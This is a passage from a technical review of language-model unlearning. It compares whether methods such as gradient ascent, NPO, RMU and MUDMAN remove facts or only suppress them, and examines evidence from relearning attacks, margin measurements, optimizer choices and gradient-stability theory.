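We can also learn little from the line about the order of events in training, because every point on it contains the whole final update at reduced strength. If training had spent 100 steps on suppression and the next 1,000 on removal, the midpoint would contain half of each, so $t$ does not measure time. The line does show how much of the finished update can be applied before each score drops.

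Checkpoints saved during training are better evidence of how unlearning progresses. *RippleBench* (2025), a benchmark with questions at increasing distance in meaning from the unlearned topic, compared eight successive checkpoints of Llama 3 8B Instruct for several methods. Accuracy fell steadily with RMU and fluctuated with gradient difference. With ELM, accuracy near the unlearned topic dropped sharply at the early checkpoints and then partly recovered. This recovery is the opposite of what the stage account predicts, though these scores also measure only outputs.

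Cheng and Amiri also tested the straight line between the weights of each unlearned model and those of a model retrained without the forget set. Earlier work on image classifiers suggests that two models rely on similar features if the loss does not rise suddenly along such a line. On the forgetting scores, only NPO produced models connected to the retrained model in this way. This indirect evidence suggests that most methods produce a different kind of model than removal would, even when the scores look alike.

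### A network where gradient ascent removes an example

Gradient ascent can undo the influence of a training example, at least in a small network. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025) proved this in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* for a binary classifier with one layer of trained neurons and fixed output weights.

The proof starts from a known result about training. If a network like this trains for long enough, its weights approach the direction of a solution, called a KKT point, to the problem of classifying every example by a margin of at least 1 with the smallest possible weights. At such a point, the weights are a sum with one term for each training example:

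$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\, y_i\,\nabla_\theta N(x_i,\theta), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

Here $N(x_i,\theta)$ is the network's output on example $x_i$, and $y_i$ is its label. Gradient ascent on example $l$ moves the weights in the direction $-y_l\nabla_\theta N(x_l,\theta)$. A single step of the right size therefore subtracts that example's term and leaves the others unchanged.

The remaining network is nearly a solution for the other examples, as long as the subtraction barely changes their margins. To guarantee this, Melamed and colleagues assume that the original network is close to a KKT point, that the inputs have squared lengths within 10% of 1, and that any two inputs are nearly orthogonal. The dot product of two inputs can be at most $\epsilon_d/(4mn)$, where $m$ is the number of examples, $n$ is the number of neurons, and $\epsilon_d$ is at most 0.01.

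By their definition, unlearning succeeds when the unlearned weights have a high cosine similarity to some approximate KKT point for the remaining data. The theorem guarantees a similarity of at least $1-82\epsilon_d/m$, which is 0.992 for 100 examples and $\epsilon_d = 0.01$. A retrained network would necessarily meet this standard, but many other networks might too. The result for linear classifiers is stronger. Their margin problem has only one solution, so the unlearned classifier ends up close to the retrained one.

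The theorem gives a case where gradient ascent removes what a network learned instead of only hiding it. The removal takes one step, so this is not an example of suppression followed by removal.

The theorem's conditions are also far from those of a language model. With 100 examples and 100 neurons, it requires any two inputs to have a dot product of at most 0.00000025. Random vectors of length 1 would typically need about $10^{13}$ dimensions to be that close to perpendicular. The result may hold under looser conditions than the proof requires, but forget texts aren't even approximately perpendicular. In Llama 3.2 1B, the weight updates for the capitals of France and Spain had a similarity of 84%. Assuming nearly perpendicular inputs rules out the shared component that receives almost all of the update in the 400-example model.

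The step size matters too. If the step is $s$ times the right size, the network keeps $(1-s)\lambda_l$ of the example's contribution. At twice the right size, this is $-\lambda_l$, roughly as if the network had trained on the example with the wrong label. Melamed and colleagues tried different step sizes on a network trained on ten points in 1,000 dimensions, and the result was further from a solution the more the step differed from the right size. To handle several examples, they use one combined step with a coefficient for each example. Unlearning a language model usually takes many steps, and the forget loss doesn't show when an example's contribution has reached zero.

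A language model that has just learned a few hundred facts by fine-tuning may be somewhat closer to this setting than one that learned them in pretraining. Deeb and Roger found that gradient difference left far less recoverable information about fine-tuned birthdays than about pretrained facts, which is consistent with this. Ren and colleagues doubt that reversing the sign of the loss can undo effects that pretraining spread across the weights.

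### Circuits that no longer get a gradient

The optimizer might stall because a part of the network with no effect on the output gets no gradient. Sondej and colleagues propose that ordinary unlearning makes unwanted circuits dormant, so backpropagation gives them no gradient and can't erase them.

A single neuron shows how this happens. Suppose a neuron with input weights $k$ reads the stream $h$, has output $a=\max(0,\,k\cdot h)$, and writes $a\,v$ back to the stream. If $g$ is the gradient that arrives at the stream after this layer, then

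$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v} = a\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial k} = \begin{cases}(g\cdot v)\,h & \text{if } k\cdot h>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

When the neuron is silent, both gradients are zero. In the earlier example, 40 recall neurons each exceeded their threshold by 2 until a shared vector shifted their inputs by −3. After that shift, the forget loss cannot change the weights of any of the 40, however large its gradient at the output.

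Llama models use a smooth activation function called SiLU, so their neurons never switch off completely. The slope of SiLU at −1 is about 7% of its slope at 2, so a silenced neuron's input weights would still get a gradient, but a much smaller one.

MUDMAN, a method by Sondej and colleagues, periodically copies the main model and trains the copy, called the adversary, on the forget set, which should reactivate dormant circuits. It then computes the unlearning gradient in the adversary, scales it to a fixed size, and applies it to the main model, skipping any weight where the unlearning and retain gradients have opposite signs.

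Some of the best evidence for dormancy comes from a rejected variant of the method, which computed the forget-set gradient once, in the original model, and reused it throughout instead of training an adversary. Early in unlearning, this worked about as well as the full method, which makes sense if a gradient computed while the circuits are active still targets them after they become inactive. Later it fell behind, apparently because the stored gradient was out of date.

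The other evidence is less clear. Gradients shrank greatly late in unlearning, and scaling them back up made the model more resistant to relearning. In Pythia-14M, a very small model that unlearned Python code, the forget loss after relearning was 8.51 with scaling and 4.80 without. The shrinking could come from dormant circuits, or from an adversary that has relearned the texts well, because gradient ascent produces small gradients wherever a model predicts confidently.

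Tests of the adversary gave mixed results. Removing it clearly made unlearning less durable on WMDP biology questions. On other combinations of model and task, removing it sometimes made no difference or helped slightly, and the adversary didn't help at all in unlearning cruelty. The rule about gradient signs accounted for most of MUDMAN's 40% improvement over TAR, an earlier method that also trains adversaries. Sondej and colleagues offer dormancy as a hypothesis and don't report checking which neurons had gone silent.

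An explanation based on dormancy also has to account for why relearning is easy. If a silent neuron gets no gradient during unlearning, it gets none during relearning either. Sondej and colleagues rely on this when they recommend unlearning only the first matrix of each MLP layer, or the gating matrix in models that have one, because those weights can switch a neuron off, and a neuron that stays off can't relearn its old function.

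The answer probably depends on where unlearning changed the network. If it turned a neuron off by altering the neuron's own input weights, an attacker has no gradient to turn it back on. But if it added a vector earlier in the network, the weights that write this vector are still active and get a gradient. The attacker can then shrink the vector, and all the neurons it had turned off start working again at once. Dormancy therefore explains quick recovery only in the second case, which is also the one a shared direction creates.

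Other easy ways to lower forget-text likelihood still let the gradient reach the weights that store the facts. For the examples from earlier sections, the table shows how much of the gradient at the forget token's logit reaches those weights, compared with the same gradient in the original model.

| What unlearning did | Share of the push that still reaches the fact |
|---|---|
| Raised a rival token, with the recall neurons still active | All of it |
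| Lengthened the residual stream from 10 to 31.6 | About 32% |
| Silenced the recall neurons, with SiLU activations | About 7% |
| Silenced the recall neurons, with ordinary ReLU activations | None |

If unlearning has only raised a rival token's probability, further gradient ascent should keep weakening the fact unless the model breaks down first or the loss gradient vanishes.

### Losses that stop pushing

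Some forget losses do stop pushing down the likelihood of the forget text. Yin and colleagues call a loss token-saturating if its gradient on a forget token's logit has to shrink to zero as that token's probability does. NPO has this property, but gradient difference and RMU don't. Another loss that stops is UNDIAL, which trains a model toward a version of its own predictions with the forget token's logit lowered.

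NPO's fading weight $W$ is a single number for a whole answer, so one very unlikely token can greatly weaken the training signal on all the others. In some of the 1B models, Yin and colleagues measured probabilities as low as $10^{-13}$ for single answer tokens. If a token starts near certainty and falls that far, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the weight drops from 1 to about 0.1, even if no other token has changed. NPO could make "Hsiao" extremely unlikely as the first word of an answer and then do little to lower the probability of "English" at the end of it.

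AdamW's rescaling could compensate for a small forget gradient, but training usually adds a retain gradient to it. Once the forget gradient has shrunk, the retain gradient dominates the sum, and the rescaled steps mostly follow the retain gradient.

### The margin cliff

Yin and colleagues' evidence that this stops unlearning is the margin cliff described earlier. They measure the margin where the model is least certain, because most words in an answer are easy to predict even for a model that has never seen the facts. The gap between the unlearned model's average answer margin and the retrained model's was positive in 41 of 42 combinations of method and model size, though the margins on TOFU's 10% split vary. The comparison includes seven variants of NPO, one of which is CRNPO.

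| Model | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the forget set | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
| RMU | −1.22 | −1.66 | −3.62 |
| Gradient difference | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |
| CRNPO | −0.26 | +0.36 | +2.49 |

Yin and colleagues also prove a theorem about models at a local minimum of the forget loss plus a weighted retain loss. It assumes that the retain term keeps the average log-odds of the correct tokens, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, above some lower bound. They find this plausible because about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the forget questions and answers also occur in the retain set, so lowering a forget token's probability tends to raise the retain loss. They argue for the bound only where the forget loss saturates, and assume it without argument for gradient difference, RMU and UNDIAL.

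The rest of the proof is short. No rival can have more probability than $1-p$, so the margin $m$ is always at least as large as the log-odds:

$$m \ge \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the floor on the log-odds is above the retrained model's margin, the unlearned model's margin must be above it too.

Nobody can observe the floor directly, so Yin and colleagues measured the log-odds in each finished model. In 34 of the 42 cases, the log-odds exceeded the retrained model's margin, which proves a positive gap without assuming a floor. The bound is loose in the other eight cases. For example, NPO's log-odds on the 1B model were −4.30, just below the retrained margin of −4.01, although its actual margin was −2.03.

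The check supports the theory less than it appears to. It confirms that the gap is positive, which the margins already showed. Any model that still gives the correct answers a reasonable probability would pass, including the original model before unlearning. The check doesn't test whether the retain term creates a floor or whether training had converged.

This matters for their claim that longer training won't help. They argue that the floor is set by the end point of training, so more epochs won't move it, and they note that fourteen different methods stop in the same narrow band. But they don't test this by training any of the fourteen for longer. The band is also not very narrow. The margins span 2.2 on the 1B model and 6.1 on the 8B model, even without gradient difference. On the 8B model, that means the probability of the correct token relative to its strongest rival varies by a factor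 of about 450.

Some of these models seem to have hardly started forgetting. After unlearning with CRNPO, the 1B model still scored 0.89 on the average of four measures of how much of the forget set a model reproduces, compared with 0.30 after NPO. A loss can't have saturated on answers that the model still gives, so the simpler explanation in such cases is that training was too weak or too short, as the stage account would predict.

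The cliff also mostly disappears on MUSE's news articles, where eleven of thirteen methods finished within 1.1 of the retrained model's margin of −6.30. Yin and colleagues suggest that the margin is less informative on long news passages, but it is also possible that the cliff depends on TOFU.

### Training past the cliff

If unlearning stalls because the gradient fades, a loss that maintains its gradient should restart it. The margin loss that Yin and colleagues added to each unlearned model does this, because its gradient depends on how far a token's margin exceeds the retrained model's, not on the token's probability. They paired it with a term that keeps the model's behavior on general instructions close to the retrained model's.

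The new loss gave lower word overlap after relearning than the original method in all 97 comparisons, across several model sizes, forget sets and random seeds. The advantage shrank as the attacker got more data. With 20 forget examples, the average overlap was 0.18 for the new loss and 0.41 for the original method. With 100, the averages were 0.27 and 0.42, and for NPO the scores were 0.31 and 0.36.

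One of their test questions asks for the full name of an author born in Taipei who writes about leadership. After gradient difference, the model answered "Chen Wei", and after relearning it gave the correct name, Hsiao Yun-Hwa. The model that had also trained on the margin loss produced only punctuation, and after relearning it answered that the name was not provided. This difference may not mean that the margin loss removed the name, because the attacker's examples may have included other questions about Hsiao. If the attacker drew its 20 examples at random from the 400 forget questions, the chance of at least one being about her is around 60%. The model trained only with gradient difference may therefore have learned her name from the attack, while the model also trained on the margin loss may have been too damaged to learn it.

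The margin loss can also work without removing anything. It rewards a larger lead for wrong tokens, and raising a wrong token's logit is enough to produce one. Yin and colleagues prove that a relearning attacker with a limited step size can raise the margin by only a limited amount, so a model that starts further below the cliff is safer. But that argument concerns only how far below the cliff the model starts, so it would hold equally for a model that had strongly suppressed every fact without removing any.

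Their measurements of the attack suggest that relearning closes the gap easily. The margin loss had left a gradient difference model 91 below the retrained model and an NPO model 4.0 below it. Twenty steps of relearning raised their average margins by 102 and 7.2. These figures come from slightly different samples and positions, but relearning seems to have removed the extra depth about as quickly as training had added it. Part of the rise probably came from the models learning to write normal sentences again, since word overlap with the correct answers stayed low, at 0.16 and 0.25.

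The extra training also hurt general ability outside TOFU. Three of the fourteen 1B models dropped to nearly 25% accuracy on MMLU, the score expected from guessing. The 8B models generally lost less accuracy. Eleven of the fourteen stayed within 3 points of their earlier scores, but one fell from 67% to 24%.

Yin and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by pushing the margin down less on tokens that the retrained model also predicts confidently. For NPO, this raised general ability from 0.21 to 0.29 and word overlap after relearning only from 0.25 to 0.28. For gradient difference, general ability fell further, from 0.11 to 0.04. They conclude that pushing the margin down causes part of the damage, whichever tokens are targeted.

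Plain gradient ascent left a word overlap of only 0.04 after relearning, but it had already destroyed the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) found the same problem in a relearning test of eleven WMDP versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Models whose general behavior had collapsed recovered little, while a model unlearned with RMU regained 27 points of accuracy and one with Adaptive RMU regained 30.

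In that test, models whose internal structure had changed more on the forget topic tended to recover more, with a rank correlation of 0.65, so large internal changes are not a sign of removal. The correlation may partly reflect how much accuracy each model had lost, since a model that loses more has more to regain.

### What would separate slow removal from a stall

Most of the evidence fits both accounts:

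| Observation | If removal is slow | If the optimizer stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Recital fails before answers do along the straight line | Suppression comes before removal | Recital is easier to disrupt, and the whole update may be suppression |
| Most methods stop above the retrained model's margin | Training ended too early | The retain term outweighs a fading push |
| Gradients shrink late in unlearning | The remaining change is slow | The circuits are dormant |
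| A loss that keeps pushing reduces recovery | It reaches the slow stage sooner | It restarts a push that had stopped, or buries the facts deeper |

Even a complete stall might not last, because AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step whether or not it gets a gradient. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, a weight changed only by decay would take about 7 million steps to halve. A dormant circuit could therefore fade on a timescale as long as the one Luo and colleagues observed, but the TOFU experiments described earlier run for 1,000 steps or fewer.

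The clearest test would be a long unlearning run on facts whose location in the model is known. Deeb and Roger's method provides such facts by teaching a model random birthdays with half of its layers frozen. Researchers could then unlearn the birthdays in the layers that hold them, using NPO with a retain term, for 100 times the usual number of steps. At several checkpoints, they would retrain the model on half of the birthdays, test it on the other half, and compare its score with that of a model that never learned any of them. They would also record the size of the forget gradient in the layers that hold the birthdays.

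If removal is only slow, recovery should fall steadily toward the level of the model that never learned the birthdays, while general ability holds. If the optimizer stalls, recovery should stay about the same from the early checkpoints to the last, and the gradient in those layers should shrink nearly to zero. None of the studies above measured this. Checkpoints where general ability has collapsed would not be evidence for either explanation.

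Two more runs could show what causes a stall, both starting from a checkpoint where recovery has stopped falling. The first would replace NPO with a loss whose gradient doesn't fade and keep the same retain term. The second would keep NPO but take its gradient from an adversary trained on the forget set. If dormant neurons cause the stall, only the second run should lower recovery further, because a stronger gradient at the output won't reach those neurons. If saturation is the cause, the first run should be enough, but the second might also work, because the adversary makes the forget texts likely again and so restores NPO's gradient. The first run is therefore the more informative test of which explanation is right.

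## Whether the loss, the optimizer or the pretrained model is responsible

Training may lower forget-text likelihood without removing the facts because of the loss, the optimizer or the pretrained model, and each explanation implies a different fix. If the loss is the cause, a better forget loss should remove the facts with the same optimizer and starting weights. If the optimizer targets what the forget texts have in common too directly, a different update rule should help even with an old loss. If pretraining stored the facts in a form that overlaps with everything else, changing the loss or the optimizer may not help much. Several experiments vary one of these three factors, but none keeps everything else fixed.

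### Changing the loss

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, compared forget losses using the gradient effect, or G-effect. It is the dot product of the gradient of the forget loss $L$ with the gradient of the ordinary prediction loss $R$, measured on either the forget set or the retain set:

$$e_{\mathrm{forget}}=\nabla_\theta R(\mathrm{forget})\cdot\nabla_\theta L, \qquad e_{\mathrm{retain}}=\nabla_\theta R(\mathrm{retain})\cdot\nabla_\theta L$$

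A small descent step of size $\eta$ on $L$ changes $R$ by about $-\eta e$, so a good forget loss should have a strongly negative $e_{\mathrm{forget}}$ and an $e_{\mathrm{retain}}$ of zero or more.

For gradient ascent, $L$ is $-R(\mathrm{forget})$, so $e_{\mathrm{forget}}$ is minus the squared length of the forget gradient. When Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of TOFU in about 60 steps, $e_{\mathrm{forget}}$ fell from near zero to about −350,000, which means a gradient length of about 590. $e_{\mathrm{retain}}$ fell by a similar amount. NPO's values were much smaller in magnitude and returned to zero sooner, but $e_{\mathrm{retain}}$ stayed negative overall for the forget losses studied. We would expect this if forget and retain texts share directions in the weights, since reweighting the forget texts does not remove those directions from the gradient.

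Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse under gradient ascent to how it weights tokens. They write a token's gradient as $\frac{1}{p}\nabla p$, which gives the most weight to tokens the model has already suppressed. Those tokens do get larger gradients, but $\nabla p$ contains a factor of $p$, so the gradient on the token's logit is only $1-p$, which can't exceed 1. A gradient norm of 590 must come from the layers below the logits, where Garg and colleagues also saw gradients grow enormously.

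Their two main replacements shrink the push as a token becomes unlikely. Weighted gradient ascent multiplies each token's term by $p^\alpha$, and token-wise NPO applies NPO's fading weight to each token separately instead of to the whole text. With their settings for this split ($\alpha=5$ and $\beta=4$), and treating the weights as constants, the push on the logit of a token that started at 0.98 is:

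| Current probability | Gradient ascent | Weighted gradient ascent | Token-wise NPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.059 | 0.083 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.000009 | 0.0002 |

The comparison uses the same optimizer and a retain penalty with each loss. Models are scored by extraction strength, which is high when a model can complete the original answer from a short piece of it. The last column is TOFU's comparison with a retrained model on a log scale, where values closer to zero are better.

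| Loss | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set | Log p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | −32.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.03 | −12.4 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.17 | −10.0 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.005 | 0.47 | −16.3 |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.016 | 0.50 | −32.1 |

The new losses clearly do less damage. But token-wise NPO cut extraction almost fiftyfold and still looked as different from a retrained model as the original model did. Wang and colleagues treat this as a disagreement between metrics, though suppression would also produce this result.

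The loss therefore affects how much of the model's other ability remains, but the experiment doesn't show that it affects how training lowers the likelihood of the forget text. Reweighting doesn't change the direction of each token's gradient, and the experiment included no relearning test to check whether the facts were gone.

### Whether unlearning acts early or late in the network

The G-effect can also be split by layer, because each layer's weights contribute their own part of the dot product. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the first third of the layers had by far the largest values, and the input embeddings contributed almost nothing. Under gradient ascent, the output matrix also had a large value that didn't return to zero, which they take as a sign that the matrix was rescaling the logits. Under NPO, the output matrix's value stayed negligible.

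This doesn't necessarily contradict the multilingual study, in which activations changed direction mainly in the last third of the layers. A large gradient in a layer shows that the loss is sensitive to that layer's weights, not that the weights moved far. Wang and colleagues' derivation of the G-effect assumes plain gradient descent, but they used AdamW in their benchmark runs, and AdamW takes steps of similar size for weights with large and small gradients.

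Comparing activations doesn't show where a change began. A small change in layer 3 passes through every later layer and may grow on the way, so a difference that becomes visible at layer 25 could have started in any earlier layer. A better test would restore the original weights in one third of an unlearned model at a time and check which third brings the answers back. Until someone does this, the layer findings are weak evidence that unlearning happens in the later layers.

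### Changing the optimizer

Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the forget loss and changed the optimizer. They rank optimizers by how much information about the loss each one uses. Sophia estimates curvature as well as the gradient, and Adam uses the gradient. Sign-based versions keep only whether each weight should go up or down. Zeroth-order methods compute no gradient at all. They evaluate the loss at pairs of randomly shifted weights and estimate

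$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i)-f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

where the $u_i$ are random directions and $\mu$ is a small distance. On average this equals the gradient of a smoothed loss, $\mathbb{E}[f(\theta+\mu u)]$, which is low only where the loss is low throughout a neighborhood. Lang and colleagues argue that forgetting found this way should survive later disturbances of the weights, such as fine-tuning.

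They tested this on MUSE with NPO and gradient difference, using two seven-billion-parameter models. After unlearning, they either rounded the weights to four bits or fine-tuned for 100 steps on part of the forget set. These are the scores for questions about the Harry Potter books after NPO:

| Optimizer | Forget questions | After relearning | Retain questions | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
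| None (original model) | 59.4 | 36.8 | 66.9 | 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 | 34.8 | 53.7 | 51.0 |
| Sign-based SGD | 0 | 20.6 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| Sign-based Adam | 0 | 25.8 | 35.9 | 52.5 |
| Zeroth-order | 23.9 | 16.4 | 36.6 | 21.1 |
| Adam and zeroth-order in turn | 0 | 0 | 54.8 | 38.5 |

The attack lowered even the original model's score, to 36.8. The Adam model recovered almost completely relative to that baseline.

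The zeroth-order model had the lowest final forget score among the single optimizers, but that score is misleading. The model had forgotten less than the others before fine-tuning, and it then lost retain answers too during fine-tuning. After the attack, its forget score was 78% of its retain score, compared with 73% for the original model, so it was no longer forgetting selectively.

The alternating optimizer gave a much stronger result. The unlearned model scored zero on the forget questions even after relearning and kept most of its retain answers. The method did less well on news articles. With NPO, the forget score after relearning was 32.0, against 54.4 for the original model, and the retain score was 34.0, against 48.2. With gradient difference, relearning raised the forget score from 25.7 to 40.0.

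A score of zero also isn't the right target, because a model that never trained on the forget text can still score well above it. On TOFU, Lang and colleagues report that a retrained model's answers share about 40% of their words with the correct ones, compared with 1.8% for the alternating optimizer and zero for Adam.

In a test on WMDP's biology questions, Zephyr-7B was unlearned with NPO or RMU and then fine-tuned on 40 forget examples for increasing numbers of epochs. The alternating optimizer resisted this attack better than Adam, sign-based Adam and SAM, a method designed to find flat regions of the loss. The zeroth-order model looked worse than the rest before the attack, but after more epochs it resisted better than even the alternating one. With RMU, the zeroth-order model lost general ability, averaging 41.5 on three general tests, compared with 53.4 for Adam and 53.3 for the original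 model. With NPO, however, it kept more general ability than the Adam model, 41.1 against 33.1.

To see whether the optimizers had found different solutions, Lang and colleagues mixed the weights of pairs of unlearned models, as Cheng and Amiri did. Scores stayed stable across mixtures of the Adam model with the sign-based ones, but not with the zeroth-order one. They conclude that sign-based training ends in the same region of the loss as Adam, while zeroth-order training reaches a separate region. The sign-based result fits the relearning results, in which sign-based methods gave only "occasional gains", and is unsurprising because Adam already moves most weights by similar amounts.

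Their explanation for why sign-based training survives rounding is less convincing. They describe the sign operation as a denoiser that maps disturbed weights to the same discrete values, but it acts on the update, so the weights themselves don't end up at discrete values.

A simpler explanation for the zeroth-order results is random noise in the updates. With ten random directions in a model of seven billion weights, the gradient estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.00004 with the true gradient. Averaging over steps, as the paper's version does, improves this, but most of the movement must still be random. Random changes spread over all the weights would be hard for an attacker to reverse by training along a few shared directions, and they would also damage retained abilities. Adding random noise of the same size to a model unlearned with Adam would show how much of the benefit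 comes from noise alone.

The training schedules differ too. On the Harry Potter books, the first-order optimizers ran for one pass over the data, while the zeroth-order and alternating runs had 1,000 steps and a learning rate up to five times higher. On WMDP, the first-order optimizers ran for 150 steps and the others for 400. If removal is a slow second stage, the extra training might explain some of the durability, regardless of which optimizer came last. The comparison shows that these losses have solutions other than the one Adam finds, but it doesn't isolate the cause of the difference in durability.

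### Masking the update

Sondej and colleagues also intervened after the loss, in MUDMAN. They call its rule about gradient signs disruption masking. With $g_u$ for the unlearning gradient and $g_r$ for the retain gradient at a weight, the rule is:

$$g = \begin{cases} g_u & \text{if } \mathrm{sign}(g_u)=\mathrm{sign}(g_r)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the two gradients at four weights are (3, −2, 1, −4) and (0.5, 1, 0.2, −0.1), the mask drops the second weight and keeps the other three. Each remaining pair has a positive product, so the masked gradient's dot product with the retain gradient cannot be negative. The mask thus enforces the condition that the forget losses in the G-effect study did not meet, at least for small steps and for the texts behind $g_r$. To make $g_r$ represent more than one batch, MUDMAN keeps a decaying average of past retain gradients.

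Sondej and colleagues removed one component at a time on three small models, with 14 million to about one billion parameters. For every variant, an automatic search tried hundreds of settings, each with the same amount of unlearning and relearning. It rejected any run that raised the retain loss by more than 0.05 or, in the WMDP experiments, lowered MMLU accuracy by more than one point. Removing the mask did the most harm, on both Python code and biology. The searches make these ablations fairer than most, because a variant couldn't do worse just because its learning rate was badly chosen.

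Some of their failed variants are informative as well:

- Letting the search choose what share of the weights to update led to about 50%, which is also roughly how often the signs agree.
- Penalizing every weight that mattered to any retain text, whether the update would help or hurt, did worse than the simple sign rule.
- Averaging the forget gradient over many batches didn't help, although averaging the retain gradient did.
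- Allowing only updates that shrink weights or activations, an attempt to force erasure instead of drowning facts out, didn't earn a place in the final method.

The last failure shows how hard it is to prevent shortcuts with a simple rule. Sondej and colleagues point out that a freshly initialized network has many nonzero weights but contains no learned knowledge, so small weights are a poor sign of erasure.

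Gradient normalization, which keeps the update at a constant size, had a large effect in the smallest model tested with MUDMAN. Sign-based steps, which also have a constant size, barely improved resistance to relearning in Lang and colleagues' experiments. The baselines explain much of this difference. Without normalization, MUDMAN's steps shrink along with the gradient, whereas Lang and colleagues' baseline uses Adam, which already rescales the steps. Keeping the steps from shrinking helps, but reducing the gradient to its sign adds little beyond that.

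The mask's success implies that which weights the update changes matters even when the loss stays the same. However, the attacker always fine-tuned on forget data. Sondej and colleagues say that a test on separate facts, like Deeb and Roger's, would be needed to settle whether MUDMAN removes capabilities or only makes them harder to recover. The group's later method, RepSelect, works on whole directions instead of single weights.

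### Starting from a different model

The mask only works if there are weights on which forgetting and retaining don't conflict, and their number depends on the model. If the entries of the forget and retain gradients follow a joint normal distribution with cosine similarity $\rho$, a gradient ascent step on the forget loss has the same sign as a descent step on the retain loss for a fraction $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the weights. The roughly 50% agreement in MUDMAN corresponds to a similarity near zero. At a similarity of 0.99, only 4.5% of the weights would pass the mask.

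Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, found similarities that high in image classifiers. Grokking is a jump in a network's accuracy on new data long after it has fitted its training data. On CIFAR-10, they compared the best early checkpoint with one from around 500,000 steps, after the jump. The cosine similarity between the gradients on the forget and retain images fell from 0.990 to 0.521 in a small convolutional network, and from 0.999 to 0.426 in a ResNet. By the formula above, the share of weights free of conflict would rise from 1.4% to 36% in the ResNet.

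They then unlearned 15% or 50% of the images in two classes. These are the accuracies for the ResNet at 15%, where Fisher forgetting is a method that adds noise to the weights that matter most for the forget set:

| Checkpoint and method | New images | Retain images | Forget images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, before unlearning | 73.7% | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| Early, gradient ascent | 69.7% | 75.2% | 75.6% |
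| Early, Fisher forgetting | 71.8% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| Grokked, before unlearning | 80.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Grokked, gradient ascent | 80.4% | 81.0% | 70.9% |
| Grokked, Fisher forgetting | 80.9% | 99.4% | 80.4% |

Liang and Li count lower accuracy on forget images as better, but a classifier retrained without those images would classify them about as accurately as other unseen images. By that standard the last row is close to ideal, while gradient ascent lowered forget accuracy too far and lost much of the grokked model's accuracy on the retain images. So starting from a better model helped both methods but did not fix gradient ascent.

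The early checkpoint had not yet fitted its training images and the grokked one had fitted them all, so the two differ in more than how they generalize. When a network fits nearly everything, its gradients are tiny and depend on the few examples it fits least well, and this alone could lower the similarity. A better comparison is with a network that has fitted the data but not yet grokked. Liang and Li test such networks only with gradient ascent, in a plot over many ResNet checkpoints. In that plot, forget accuracy after unlearning stayed close to retain accuracy until grokking and then dropped below it, which supports their account.

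Their evidence from language models is weaker. Phi-1.5 did not grok on TOFU, so they trained it for 100 epochs and sorted the questions by how much their loss fell after epoch 20. Questions whose loss fell by less than 0.01 counted as "locally grokked", and those whose loss fell by more than 0.5 as ungrokked. After gradient ascent on 50 questions, extraction strength was 0.344 for locally grokked questions and 0.518 for ungrokked ones, and the model also kept slightly more of its retain answers with the locally grokked questions. But the locally grokked questions are the ones the model learned early, which is nearly the reverse of delayed generalization. Both groups also have the same listed starting score, 0.597, although they contain different questions, so the gap may partly predate unlearning. They didn't measure gradient similarity in Phi-1.5 or run a relearning test, and all the evidence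 about how grokking reorganizes gradients comes from image models.

### Why some models stay where they are

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, treat the same overlap as a question of stability. Suppose training has reached a minimum at which every example's gradient is zero, and let $w$ be a small displacement from it. With gradient descent on the retain set, ascent on the forget set and a weight $\alpha$ on forgetting, the average update is

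$$w_{k+1}=\left[I-\eta(1-\alpha)H_R+\eta\alpha H_F\right]w_k$$

$H_R$ and $H_F$ are the Hessians of the loss on the retain and forget sets, and they describe its curvature. If the displacement shrinks, the model stays where it was and unlearning fails, but if it grows, the model leaves the minimum.

With a step size of 0.1, $\alpha=0.3$ and a curvature of 2, each step multiplies the displacement by 0.92 along a direction that both the forget and retain sets use. The retain term pulls the model back along such a direction, so almost none of the displacement is left after 100 steps. Along a direction that only the forget set uses, the factor is 1.06, and 100 steps enlarge the displacement about 340 times.

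Random batches add noise, which can push the model out even when the average update would hold it in place. Chang and Khanna prove that it diverges if

$$\lambda_{\max}(D)\ \ge\ \frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma}{\eta\left((1-\alpha)n_f\sqrt{n_r/B-1}+\alpha n_r\sqrt{n_f/B-1}\right)}$$

where $D$ is an average of the two sets' Hessians, $n_f$ and $n_r$ are the sizes of the sets, and $B$ is the batch size. The coherence $\sigma$ measures how well the curvature of different retain–forget pairs lines up. Higher coherence raises the threshold, so models whose examples all curve the loss in the same directions resist unlearning. In simulations with 50 retain and 50 forget examples and artificial Hessians, the predicted boundary closely matched the observed one, especially for batches of ten or more.

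This theory gives a reason why the retain term would block removal of anything that retain texts also use. It doesn't explain why simple changes come first, because under it any move away from the minimum counts as unlearning, including raising a rival token's probability or adding one vector. The theory also fits TOFU better than WMDP. A model fine-tuned on TOFU gives its answers a probability near 1, so the gradients are small at the start, but Llama 3.1 8B gave the WMDP biology answers an average probability of only 16% before unlearning.

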